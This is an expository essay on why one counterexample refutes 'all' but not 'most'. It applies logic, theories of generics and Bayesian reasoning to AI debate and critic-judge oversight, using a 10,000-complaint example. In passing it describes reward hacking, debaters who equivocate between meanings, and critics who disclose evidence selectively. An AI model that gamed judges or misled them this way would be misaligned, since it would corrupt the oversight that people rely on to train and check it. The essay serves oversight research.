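# Judging "usually", "on average" and "in 90 percent of cases" when a critic shows one exception

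## Why one counterexample refutes "all" but not "most"

A statistical generalization is a claim about how often something holds in a group of cases, or about its average there. Two examples are the claim that trains on a line usually run on time and the claim that police rearrest 67.5 percent of released prisoners within three years, which comes from the open textbook chapter *Inductive Arguments and Statistical Generalizations* (LibreTexts). A universal claim covers every case in the group, so a single exception refutes it. An exception usually does not refute a statistical generalization, although people often react as if it did.

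Logicians have written about this mistake for centuries. It has recently become a practical problem in AI research, where developers are testing setups in which one AI system makes a claim, another looks for faults, and a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) decides whether the claim stands.

### What it takes to refute a claim

The philosopher Stephen Maitzen (2016) contrasts "All swans are white" with "Swans tend to be white". One black swan falsifies the first claim. The second can be true even if there are many black swans, though it may be false in some parts of Australia. Maitzen also explains that listeners expect exceptions to a statement of tendency because a speaker in a position to say "all" would have said it. That is why "Triangles tend to have three sides" sounds odd. Someone who says "usually" has in effect conceded that exceptions exist, so an opponent who then produces one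 adds little.

Aristotle defined a refutation as "a proof of the contradictory", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*. The contradictory is the statement that must be true if the claim is false. If the claim is that a company handled all 10,000 customer complaints correctly, the contradictory is that it mishandled at least one, and a single mishandled complaint proves that. If the claim is that the company handled at least 90 percent correctly, the contradictory is that it handled fewer than 90 percent correctly, and proving that takes at least 1,001 mishandled complaints. One mishandled complaint proves only that the figure is below 100 percent.

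| Claim about 10,000 complaints | Exceptions it allows | Exceptions that refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The company handled all of them correctly | 0 | 1 |
| At least 99 percent | 100 | 101 |
| At least 90 percent | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| More than half | 4,999 | 5,000 |

A claim that at least a share *p* of *N* cases have some property allows up to (1 − *p*) × *N* exceptions. A universal claim allows none, because its *p* is 1.

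A single case can refute a "most" claim only when the count is right at the threshold. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who claims that 50 out of 99 published papers support a hypothesis. If one of those 50 turns out to be wrong, the majority is gone. Someone who claims 66 of the 99 can lose 16 and keep the majority. One bad complaint would likewise refute the claim about the complaints if somebody had listed exactly 9,000 as correct and the bad one was on that list. A bad complaint from outside the list would not affect the claim, which already allowed for it.

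Claims about averages are a little different, because the size of the exception matters as well as its existence. Suppose the claim is that a company answers complaints within two days on average, and a critic finds one that took forty. Over 10,000 complaints, those 38 extra days raise the average by about five and a half minutes. But one mistaken payout of $1 million raises the average payout over the same 10,000 complaints by $100. So a single case can overturn a claim about an average, but only if the case is extreme enough or the group is small enough, which anyone who has the figures can check.

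### Two opposite errors

Textbooks of logic describe two mistakes that people make with generalizations, and they run in opposite directions.

One error is to treat a rule of thumb as if it had no exceptions. Fallacy Files' *The Fallacy of Accident* gives the stock example: birds can fly, Tweety the penguin is a bird, therefore Tweety can fly. The name "accident" goes back to Aristotle, although the modern fallacy has little more than a historical link to what he discussed by that name. It is also commonly called sweeping generalization. AU Press' *Critical Thinking, Logic, and Argument* illustrates it with speed limits, which bind cars in general but not an ambulance on its way to an emergency. A manager makes this error by telling an angry customer that because the company handles complaints well, it must have handled hers well.

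The other error, called hasty generalization or converse accident, is to draw a general conclusion from one case or a few unusual ones. It joined the standard list of fallacies later, when the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, by Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, included faulty induction among its sophisms. AU Press gives the example of a driver who crashed, could not get out of her seat belt quickly and suffered bad burns. Someone concludes from this that wearing a seat belt is more dangerous than going without. The belt did make this accident worse, but the conclusion fails because it ignores the far larger number of crashes in which belts help.

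Lander University's *Converse Accident* discusses a 2012 argument by the columnist Cal Thomas against the American president's statement that he had helped restore respect for America around the world. Thomas cited two recent events in which protesters in the Middle East burned American flags and attackers in Libya killed several Americans. *Converse Accident* classifies his argument as a hasty generalization but grants that the two events lend a small degree of probability to his conclusion. An exception to a statistical generalization is still evidence against it, though weak.

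Either error can lead a judge to reject a true claim about frequency. A judge who mistakes "at least 90 percent" for "all" will think the first bad complaint refutes the claim. Reading the claim carefully is enough to prevent this. A judge who understands the number may still take the bad complaint as typical and conclude that the true rate must be low. To avoid this second error, the judge has to think about where the complaint came from and what the other 9,999 look like.

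### Judges, critics and debates

People train AI systems partly by judging what the systems produce, which works only as long as they can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can assess others without being able to perform them, such as a robot's backflip. In the hardest tasks, the person cannot assess the answer unaided because it may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Li and colleagues give the current example of an AI agent that completes a whole social science research project, with many separate choices of data and method, any of which might be unsound. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight, and much of the research on it uses AI systems to help the judge.

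The simplest helper is a critic, a model whose task is to find faults in an answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose solutions to programming and logic puzzles, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge whether each solution was correct. In three of the five model pairings tested, the judge's labels were clearly more accurate with the critic than when the judge heard only the proposer's defence, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

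In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues describe, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows this single line of dispute to a point that the judge can settle, without covering beaches, prices or the weather in February. The hope is that with two strong debaters, this one line shows which answer would survive if someone examined all the others.

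In the debate method that Irving and colleagues propose, a debater must be able to win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent offered several arguments. They call this rule "subtle" when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, and suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. Similar reasoning applies to frequency claims. Someone who says that a rule holds in 90 percent of cases has already allowed for failures in the other 10 percent, so one exception does not show that they overstated the claim.

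The verdict then becomes a training signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems this way. The model wrote solutions as Alice and criticised them as Bob. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25, and training made the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Without Bob, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a failure known as reward hacking. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher.

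A mistaken verdict does harm beyond the single decision. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer withholds reward from good work. A judge who rejects accurate frequency claims whenever a critic shows one exception keeps making the second mistake and rewards the critic each time.

These methods are still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production, although Li and colleagues mention a similar method in large-scale training for mathematics, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Results also vary between judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues,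 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while weaker AI judges showed no comparable improvement in most settings and sometimes did worse.

The experiments with trained or paired critics also used programming problems and mathematics problems with final answers that are right or wrong. A program must work on every permitted input, so a critic who finds one input on which it fails has given the judge a true counterexample, which is enough to reject the program. Success on these tasks is good evidence that critics help with claims that allow no exceptions, but much weaker evidence of how a judge will handle claims that allow many.

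### Ten thousand complaints and one bad one

Suppose a company has 10,000 customer complaints on file. An AI agent reviews them and reports that the company handled at least 90 percent according to its own policy. A critic, also an AI system, has access to the same files and responds with one complaint. A customer whom the company had charged twice for one order wrote four times, received the same form letter each time and never got the refund that the policy promises. The judge checks the file and finds the critic's description accurate. The judge has time to read about 100 complaints in all.

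The judge can check only a small part of what the claim covers. If a complaint takes five minutes to read, one reader can get through 100 in a working day and all 10,000 in about five months. Hample and Dai's *Generalizing* calls a count of every member of a group a census. A census would settle the matter, but this judge cannot carry one out. The critic cannot prove its side with examples either, because it would have to show 1,001 bad complaints, about ten times what the judge has time to read. Even if the critic chose all 100 of the judge's complaints and every one was bad, the agent's report could still be true.

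Debate can in principle settle a question about a total by checking one item. Irving and colleagues give an example with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of her half-totals is wrong, and Bob says which. She divides that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. That number can decide the whole count because Alice has committed to a figure at every stage and the figures have to add up. No such figures connect the double-charged customer's file to the total, so the file shows that one complaint went wrong but not that the total is wrong.

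The critic said nothing false, which makes the case harder for the judge than a lie would be. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the general danger that an overseer can verify a true proposition and still come away with an interpretation that the debater chose for strategic reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) included hasty generalization among the rhetorical devices that together shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them.

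The judge has to settle the wording of the claim first, because the double-charged customer can't be called an exception until the judge knows which complaints the claim covers and what the policy requires. Then the judge can ask how far one exception should lower confidence in the 90 percent figure. That depends on how the critic found the case, since a search through 10,000 files will turn up something terrible at almost any company. The judge also has to avoid giving the four identical form letters too much weight just because they are easy to picture. The frequency itself still needs measuring, and the 100 readings are better used on complaints picked at random than on ones the critic chooses. Finally, the rules of the debate have to make the reward depend on the measured frequency rather than on the worst file.

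## Fixing what the claim says before testing it

General claims differ in how many exceptions their wording allows. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, quoted in *Hasty Generalization and Secundum Quid*, arranged claims in five levels: a single example, "some", "typically", "most" and "all". He described hasty generalization as pushing an argument from one level to another. A judge who has not settled the claim's level at the start will find it hard to notice when a debater changes it.

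### "Most", "usually" and "in 90 percent of cases"

Strictly, "most" means more than half, but many speakers use it for a much larger share. A company that handled 5,001 of 10,000 complaints correctly could truthfully say it handled "most" of them correctly and still mislead customers who took that to mean nine in ten.

"Usually" also leaves open what to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* groups it with "always" and "sometimes", adverbs that can range over objects, events or places. Suppose a company received 80 complaints a week for 50 weeks and handled them all correctly. Then a billing failure brought in 3,000 complaints a week for two weeks, and the company mishandled every one. The claim that it usually handled complaints correctly is true if we count weeks (50 of 52) but false if we count complaints (4,000 of 10,000).

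A percentage is clearer, but "in 90 percent of cases" can still mean exactly 90, about 90 or at least 90. If the company handled 9,500 of 10,000 complaints correctly, "at least 90 percent" is true, but "exactly 90 percent" is false because there were too few exceptions. Whether "about 90 percent" is true depends on how much leeway the speaker intended.

### Averages

"On average" normally refers to the mean, the total divided by the number of cases. Some people use it for the median, the middle value when the cases are sorted by size. Suppose a company received 100 complaints and answered 99 of them in one day each and the last in 101 days. The total is 200 days, so the mean is two days, but the median is one. "We answer in two days on average" is true of the mean, although no customer waited two days and 99 waited only one.

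Without the slow complaint, the mean would have been one day instead of two. If that complaint had taken 1,001 days, the mean would have been 11 days, but the median would still have been one. The median rises above one day only if at least 50 of the 100 complaints take longer than a day.

Although one case can move a mean this far, it cannot show what the mean is. A critic who produces the 101-day complaint has told the judge nothing about the other 99. If they took one day each, the mean is two days, and if they took 30 days each, it is about 31. Since no answer takes less than zero days, the one complaint proves only that the mean is at least 1.01 days. That refutes "under one day on average" but not "two days on average". To refute the second claim, the critic needs the total number of days for all 100 complaints, or a good estimate of it.

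### "Probably"

"Probably" often concerns a single case, as in "the company probably handled this complaint correctly". The speaker may have been right to say so even if the company mishandled it, because claims with a 90 percent chance of being true are false one time in ten. A critic can point to evidence that should have lowered the probability, or check the speaker's record. If someone has said "90 percent likely" about 1,000 complaints and the company handled only 700 of them correctly, the stated probabilities were too high.

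In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano show how a judge who looks only at single outcomes rewards exaggeration. Suppose an honest debater gives an event its correct probability of 98 percent, and a dishonest debater says 99.99 percent. If the judge picks whoever came closer to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead use a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. One such rule gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. Compared with the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains about 0.02 points each of the 98 times the event happens and loses about 5.3 each of the two times it doesn't, a net loss of roughly 8.6 points over 100 cases.

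### Generics

The agent might have written just "The company handles complaints according to policy". Linguists call a general statement like this, with no stated quantity, a generic. Scientists often use generics too. Lemeire's *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* gives the example "Americans overestimate social class mobility".

Counting exceptions is not enough to refute a generic, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about what would be enough. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most Canadians are right-handed. Yet people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred does. Adding "usually" can reverse the verdict, since people reject "books are paperbacks" but accept "books are usually paperbacks".

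One family of theories holds that a generic is true if enough members of the group have the property, a view that Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, calls inductivist. "Enough" cannot mean a majority, given the ticks and the Canadians. In Cohen's own theory, a generic can be true because a member of the group is more likely than not to have the property, or because it is more likely to have it than a member of comparable groups. The generic about ticks is true in the second way. Cohen adds that the condition must hold in every salient subgroup, which explains why "bees are sterile" is false even though most bees are sterile, since queens are not. Critics have found counterexamples, such as "humans are autistic", which people do not accept even though humans are more likely than other mammals to be autistic.

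Other theories appeal to what is normal, and Nickel (2008), in *Generics and the Ways of Normality*, contrasts them with theories based on majorities. In Asher, Morreau and Pelletier's version, "dogs have four legs" is true because every dog would have four legs if things had gone normally for it, so a dog that lost a leg in an accident is no counterexample. This approach suggests why "Canadians are right-handed" fails, since nothing abnormal has happened to a left-handed Canadian. It has more trouble with the ticks, because carrying Lyme disease is not normal for a tick. *More Truths about Generic Truth* maintains that the normality account can answer the same objection about mosquitoes and the West Nile virus.

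The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues instead that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, which responds to what is dangerous or characteristic as well as to what is common. On her account, people accept the sentence about ticks because a tick can make them ill. They reject the one about Canadians because left-handers have a definite alternative property, whereas an uninfected tick merely lacks the disease. Experiments support the part about danger, since people accept a new generic when fewer members of the group have the property if that property is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the part about alternatives less well tested.

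In Tessler and Goodman's model, a speaker uses a generic when it would bring the listener's estimate of the frequency closer to the truth. Listeners expect almost no animals of any kind to carry Lyme disease, so the sentence about ticks usefully raises their estimate from near zero to a low figure. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) applies the model to "Sharks don't eat people". This is true of nearly all sharks, but a listener would conclude that no sharks eat people, so the model predicts only about a 40 percent chance that the sentence is accepted. The model predicts people's judgments of generics very accurately.

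A claim's meaning also depends on its context. In earlier work, Sterken observed that "cats are black" seems to require all cats to be black when parents are teaching a child what cats are, but only some when it answers a teacher who asks what colours cats come in.

The judge should see how much these theories leave open to dispute, but does not have to choose between them. An agent who relies on normality can call each mishandled complaint abnormal, and then no number of them refutes "the company handles complaints properly". A critic can also offer a generic, such as "this company keeps its customers' money". Like the sentence about ticks, it describes something harmful, and people might accept it on the basis of 100 cases in 10,000.

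People also infer too much from a generic once they accept it. In experiments by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, people often accepted a generic about an unfamiliar animal if 50, 30 or even 10 percent of the animals had the property. But when people heard only the generic and estimated the percentage, they gave very high figures, often 100.

Ordinary usage does not settle what a generic means either. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, collected 2,873 generic and quantified sentences from web pages and Reddit. They used language models to find whether "all", "most" or "some" best fitted each generic. "All" and "most" each fitted about 40 percent of the generics, and "some" about 18 percent. The share for "all" may be too high, because language models, like people, tend to overextend generics. Still, a generic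 in a report could plausibly mean any of the three, so the judge should ask for a number. They should also write it down, because people often remember a sentence with "most" or "all" as a generic.

### Agreeing on the claim before anyone shows a case

A claim about frequency is ready to test when both sides have agreed on five things.

| What to state | Vague version | Agreed version |
|---|---|---|
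| Reference class | "Customer complaints" | All 10,000 complaints on file, open or closed, with repeated letters about one problem counted as one complaint |
| Property | "Handled according to policy" | The customer received what the written policy promises, by the policy's deadline |
| Threshold | "Nearly always" | At least 90 percent |
| Period | "Recently" | Complaints received from January to December 2025 |
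| Tolerance | "Roughly" | A shortfall of up to one percentage point does not refute the claim |

The reference class can decide the result. The customer whom the company charged twice wrote four times, so her case is four exceptions if the judge counts letters and one if the judge counts problems. Leaving out open complaints would change the result even more. Suppose the company handled 8,000 complaints correctly and 500 incorrectly, and has not yet resolved the other 1,500. It can report that it correctly handled 94 percent of closed complaints or 80 percent of all complaints. The double-charged customer never got her refund, so if her complaint is still open, the 94 percent figure excludes her.

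An overall figure can also hide a bad subgroup. If 600 of the 10,000 complaints concerned double charges, and the company mishandled 500 of those but no others, it handled 95 percent of all complaints correctly but only 17 percent of those about double charges. A critic who shows this has found something important, but it does not refute the claim about all complaints. It is a claim about a smaller reference class, and the judge should test it separately.

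The tolerance matters because the judge can read only about 100 files and so can only estimate the frequency. Without an agreed tolerance, the two sides will argue afterwards about whether 89.5 percent is close enough to 90.

Both sides should agree on the wording before anyone presents a case, and preferably before the critic searches the files. Once debaters have read about the double charge, they know which definition of "handled" will help them. Li and colleagues include a similar step in their debate protocol, in which all parties agree at the start on the rule, such as "all" or "majority", for combining answers about the parts into an answer about the whole.

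Someone outside the debate can settle the remaining questions of meaning. In their experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano used a "question-definer", who answered questions about the wording without seeing the debate. For the complaints, this could be the manager who commissioned the review, as long as the manager hasn't seen the critic's example.

### How each side uses a vague claim

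If the parties don't fix the claim first, either side can change it during the argument. Suppose the agent writes that the company "nearly always" follows its policy and concludes that the complaints department needs no review. The critic shows that the company failed to follow the policy in 3,000 of 10,000 cases. The agent answers that the company still followed it often, which is true but doesn't justify skipping the review. Philosophers call this move motte and bailey: a speaker makes a strong claim, defends only a weaker one when challenged, and goes on using the strong one.

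A critic can change the claim in the other direction, bringing up the double-charged customer as if the agent had written "always" instead of "usually". A judge can easily miss the change. Many adults accept "all ducks lay eggs" although they know that male ducks don't, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that many language models read generics as universal claims.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this problem in experiments at OpenAI in 2019, where people debated physics puzzles before a judge who did not know the answer. A debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X is true in one sense and implies Y only in another sense, in which it is false. Whichever step the opponent attacks, the debater chooses the meaning that makes that step correct. The judge cannot simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters had 250 characters for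 a whole argument and were ambiguous too.

### Cross-examination

The opponent can ask the debater which meaning they intended, but by that point the debater knows which step is under attack and can choose whichever meaning helps. Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination to prevent this. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question that copy and quote its answers to the judge. The copy has no access to the debate after that statement and cannot communicate with other copies.

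In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. After two rounds, the dispute narrows to whether there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the primes are 5 and 7, but 5 also belongs to the range below. If it excludes 5, the only prime is 7. In cross-examination, the debater says that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10. With that definition on record, the judge can see that the claim of two primes is false.

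The method works the same way for the complaints. Suppose the agent argues in two steps:

1. The company handled at least 90 percent of the complaints according to policy.
2. A company with that record gives customers what it owes them, so nobody needs to review the department.

"Handled according to policy" might mean that the company sent the prescribed reply on time, which it did for 9,600 complaints, or that the customer got what the policy promises, which happened for 8,200. Step 1 is true only under the first meaning, but it supports step 2 only under the second.

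In an ordinary debate the agent could use both meanings of "handled". If the critic cites the double-charged customer against step 1, the agent can reply that the company answered all four of her letters. If the critic objects to step 2 because a letter is not a refund, the agent can reply that "handled" means the customer got the refund.

With cross-examination, the critic first questions several copies of the agent, saved when it wrote step 1. The critic asks whether a complaint counts as handled if the company sends a form letter on time but never pays the refund it owes. The copies do not know which step the critic will attack. If they all say yes, the critic attacks step 2 and shows the judge that the 90 percent includes customers who never got their money. If they all say no, the double-charged customer is an exception, and the dispute becomes whether there are more than 1,000 like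 her. If the copies disagree, the critic shows the judge the contradiction. If they refuse to answer, the critic shows the judge the refusal, and the agent can no longer rely on the phrase.

The evidence for cross-examination is still thin, consisting of several practical examples and a mathematical proof that it lets debate settle a larger class of problems. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano later wrote that they had been too optimistic about what debaters without it could achieve. Barnes and colleagues also thought that a sufficiently evasive debater might get around cross-examination. Their rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to quote. A critic could therefore quote the one odd answer, much as it showed one bad complaint out of 10,000, so the judge should ask to see all the answers.

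People cannot copy themselves, so one version of human debate gives each debater a teammate. The teammate sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answers for the debater.

The agent can cross-examine the critic as well. When the critic objects that the double-charged customer refutes the report, the agent can ask copies of the critic how many mishandled complaints it takes to refute "at least 90 percent of 10,000". The correct answer is 1,001, and a copy that gives it has conceded that her complaint alone does not refute the claim, while a copy that answers "one" has misread it.

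## How much one exception is worth as evidence

A critic can concede that it takes 1,001 mishandled complaints to refute the agent's claim and still argue that the double-charged customer makes the claim less believable. The judge can measure the strength of that argument with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

The judge first needs a specific alternative to compare with the claim, because "fewer than 90 percent" could mean any rate from just under 90 percent down to zero. Suppose the judge considers two possibilities, that the company mishandled 10 percent of the complaints, which is the most the claim allows, or that it mishandled 40 percent. Before reading anything, the judge is 80 percent confident that the rate is 10 percent.

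### If the judge draws the complaint at random

The judge picks one complaint at random and finds that the company mishandled it. The chance of this was 40 percent at the higher rate and 10 percent at the lower one, so the exception favours the higher rate by 4 to 1. The judge began with odds of 4 to 1 (80 to 20) in favour of the lower rate. These odds cancel, so the judge's confidence in the claim falls from 80 to 50 percent.

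Counting companies gives the same answer. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies mishandle 10 percent of their complaints and the other 20 mishandle 40 percent. If the judge draws one complaint at random from each company, about eight mishandled complaints will come from the 80 better companies and about eight from the 20 worse ones. A mishandled complaint is therefore equally likely to have come from either group.

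A second random exception would cut the judge's confidence to 20 percent. Properly handled complaints raise it, but more slowly. Each is only 1.5 times as probable at the lower exception rate as at the higher one (90 percent against 60), so it takes three or four to offset one exception.

These figures depend on the rates the judge compares. If the judge compares a 10 percent rate of mishandling with 12 percent, a randomly chosen case is only 1.2 times as likely to be an exception at the higher rate, and finding one lowers confidence in the claim to 77 percent. The claim also allows rates below 10 percent. If the judge thinks the rate would be about 2 percent were the claim true, a randomly chosen case is 20 times as likely to be an exception at the rival rate of 40 percent.

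### If the critic searched for it

The critic is rewarded for finding faults, so it looked for a bad complaint to show instead of drawing one at random. The judge has learned only that the critic read some number of complaints, *n*, and found at least one exception.

If the exception rate is *r*, the chance that all *n* complaints are fine is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one exception is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. For rates of 40 and 10 percent, the likelihood ratio is

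(1 − 0.6^*n*) / (1 − 0.9^*n*).

| Complaints the critic read | Chance of finding an exception if the rate is 10% | Chance if the rate is 40% | Likelihood ratio | Judge's confidence if the critic shows one exception | Judge's confidence if the critic finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 4 | 50% | 86% |
| 5 | 41% | 92% | 2.25 | 64% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.4% | 1.53 | 72% | 99.6% |
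| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | 1.14 | 78% | 99.99% |
| 50 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 1.005 | 79.9% | over 99.99% |

The ratio approaches 1 because a long enough search finds an exception at either rate. A critic who reads 50 complaints from each of the 100 imaginary companies will find an exception at all 20 of the worse ones and at nearly all of the 80 better ones. An exception is then almost no evidence of which kind of company it came from.

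The formula assumes that the critic reads complaints in random order and always shows an exception after finding one. A critic who searches the files for phrases such as "still waiting" will find an exception sooner, so the ratio approaches 1 after fewer complaints.

*Filtered evidence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The stamp would be good evidence if the buyer had picked it as the one feature to check. But an arguer who can choose among a box's many features will probably find something encouraging to mention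 even if the box is empty. The buyer has to ask how likely the arguer was to find such a feature on an empty box, just as the judge has to ask how likely the critic was to find a bad complaint at a good company.

The judge would learn far more from the critic's full results. Suppose the critic read 20 complaints and reports that exactly one was bad. If 40 percent of complaints were bad, the critic should have found about eight. Finding just one is about 550 times more probable if the rate is 10 percent than if it is 40 percent, so the judge's confidence in the claim should rise from 80 percent to over 99.9 percent. If the judge knows only that at least one of the 20 was bad, confidence should fall slightly, to 78 percent. The effect of the one double-charged customer therefore depends on what the judge knows about the other 19 complaints.

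How early the critic found the first exception is also evidence. If the first bad complaint was the fifth, the evidence slightly favours the 10 percent rate, and if it was the seventh, the evidence favours that rate by nearly 3 to 1.

### A search that finds nothing

If a critic reads 20 complaints and finds no exception, that is strong evidence for the claim. The chance of finding none is about 12 percent at the lower exception rate but less than 0.004 percent at the higher one, a ratio of more than 3,000 to 1.

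Finding no exception can change the judge's confidence much more than finding one, because it can be much less likely. The judge's confidence before the search must equal the average of the two levels it might reach afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. If the critic reads five complaints, the judge should give it about a 51 percent chance of finding an exception, which would lower confidence to 64 percent, and about a 49 percent chance of finding none, which would raise it to 97 percent. The weighted average is 80 percent, the judge's confidence before the search. If the critic reads 50, it is almost certain to find an exception, so finding one can hardly change the judge's confidence.

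The philosopher Karl Popper makes a similar point about scientific hypotheses in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). He says nothing is easier than selecting statistical evidence that favours a hypothesis, and argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it comes from a sincere attempt to overthrow it. A critic rewarded for finding faults has an incentive to make that attempt, but Popper concedes that no formula can capture sincerity. A critic would also find nothing if it read the files carelessly or could not recognise a breach of policy. The judge can check for this by adding a few complaints known to have been mishandled and seeing whether the critic finds them.

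The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2019), calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed a claim's flaws had there been any. A careful search for flaws that finds none is a severe test, and the agent's claim has passed it. If the critic shows only one badly handled complaint, the claim that the company handles complaints badly has passed no such test, because the critic could have found one at a good company too. Mayo quotes the committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who had invented data, as saying that researchers should give facts that might refute their hypothesis at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that confirm it. A critic who shows only badly handled complaints gives the well-handled ones no such chance.

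### If the judge does not know how far the critic searched

Usually the critic will not volunteer how many complaints it read. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the critic drew one complaint at random or read 50. It is tempting to take a ratio about halfway between 4 and 1.005, which would be 2.5, but this is much too high. The judge should average the chances first and then divide:

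- If the rate is 40 percent, the critic has an exception to show with a chance of 40 percent after one draw and nearly 100 percent after 50, or 70 percent on average.
- If the rate is 10 percent, those chances are 10 percent and 99.5 percent, or about 55 percent on average.

The ratio is only 1.28, so the judge's confidence falls from 80 percent to 76. The drop is small because the exception is also evidence that the critic searched. A single random draw produces a properly handled complaint 84 percent of the time, while a search of 50 files almost always turns up a badly handled one. Once the judge sees a badly handled complaint, the chance that the critic read 50 files rises from 50 percent to 86.

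*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender who runs a number of experiments that the receiver cannot observe and discloses only some of the results. A receiver who considers only the disclosed results forms what the paper calls a naive belief, as distinct from the belief of a receiver who allows for hidden results. A judge who treats the critic's complaint as a random draw and lowers their estimate to 50 percent has formed the naive belief.

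A critic can also mislead with many cases. Gao's *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies senders who can omit data but cannot forge it. Suppose the critic reads 1,000 complaints and finds that 100 of them, or 10 percent, are bad. The critic shows the judge all 100 bad ones but only 150 of the good ones. The judge sees 250 genuine complaints, 40 percent of them bad, and cannot tell this critic from one who read only 250 and showed them all.

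If the judge knew that the critic had read 1,000, the judge would ask why 750 were missing, and the critic could not mislead by leaving them out. Gao shows that a sender cannot mislead by selecting data when the receiver knows how much data the sender has. The less certain the receiver is, the more a sender can gain by leaving data out. This uncertainty also hurts honest senders who have little data, because the receiver suspects them of leaving some out.

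The judge should therefore try to find out how many complaints the critic read. The critic can commit to a number before it starts, or the filing system can log every complaint the critic opens. If neither happened, the agent can ask copies of the critic in cross-examination. If nobody can find out, the judge should assume that the critic read as many as it could. An AI critic with access to all 10,000 files may have read every one, in which case it was certain to find an exception if there was even one. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, and the judge's confidence stays at 80 percent.

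### Refuting the claim by showing cases

If the critic can show all 1,001 exceptions, it doesn't matter whether the critic picked them out on purpose. If both sides have agreed to tolerate a shortfall of one percentage point, the critic needs 1,101. The exceptions must be distinct and genuine. Checking them all would take one reader about two working weeks.

If the critic shows only 300 verified exceptions, the company mishandled at least 3 percent of its 10,000 complaints. The true rate may be higher, depending on how the critic searched. If the critic found the 300 exceptions in 750 complaints drawn at random, the rate is probably close to 40 percent and the claim is almost certainly false. If the critic read all 10,000 complaints and found only those 300, the rate is 3 percent and the claim is true.

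### Whether evidence can refute a probability

A count can settle the dispute because the claim covers a fixed set of complaints. Many statements about probability don't cover a fixed set. Suppose the agent had written that each complaint the company receives has a 90 percent chance of being handled properly. That claim covers future complaints as well as past ones, and no number of mishandled complaints strictly contradicts it, because a company with a 90 percent chance of success each time could, with extraordinary bad luck, fail 1,001 times in a row.

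Probability claims were an awkward problem for Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He considers the hypothesis that a coin lands heads half the time. If it kept coming up heads, everyone would give up the hypothesis in practice. But a fair coin can produce any finite run of heads, and we should expect such runs in a long enough series of tosses, so no such run contradicts the hypothesis. He acknowledges that this looks like "a fatal blow" to his account of science, since physicists use probability hypotheses all the time and know when to reject them.

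He answers that scientists decide to treat extremely improbable events as ruled out. A hypothesis that makes the observations extremely improbable is then "practically falsified", although logic alone does not refute it. Without such a decision, one could explain anything by chance. One could even say that particles move at random and that the law of gravity only seems to hold because of a very long run of coincidences.

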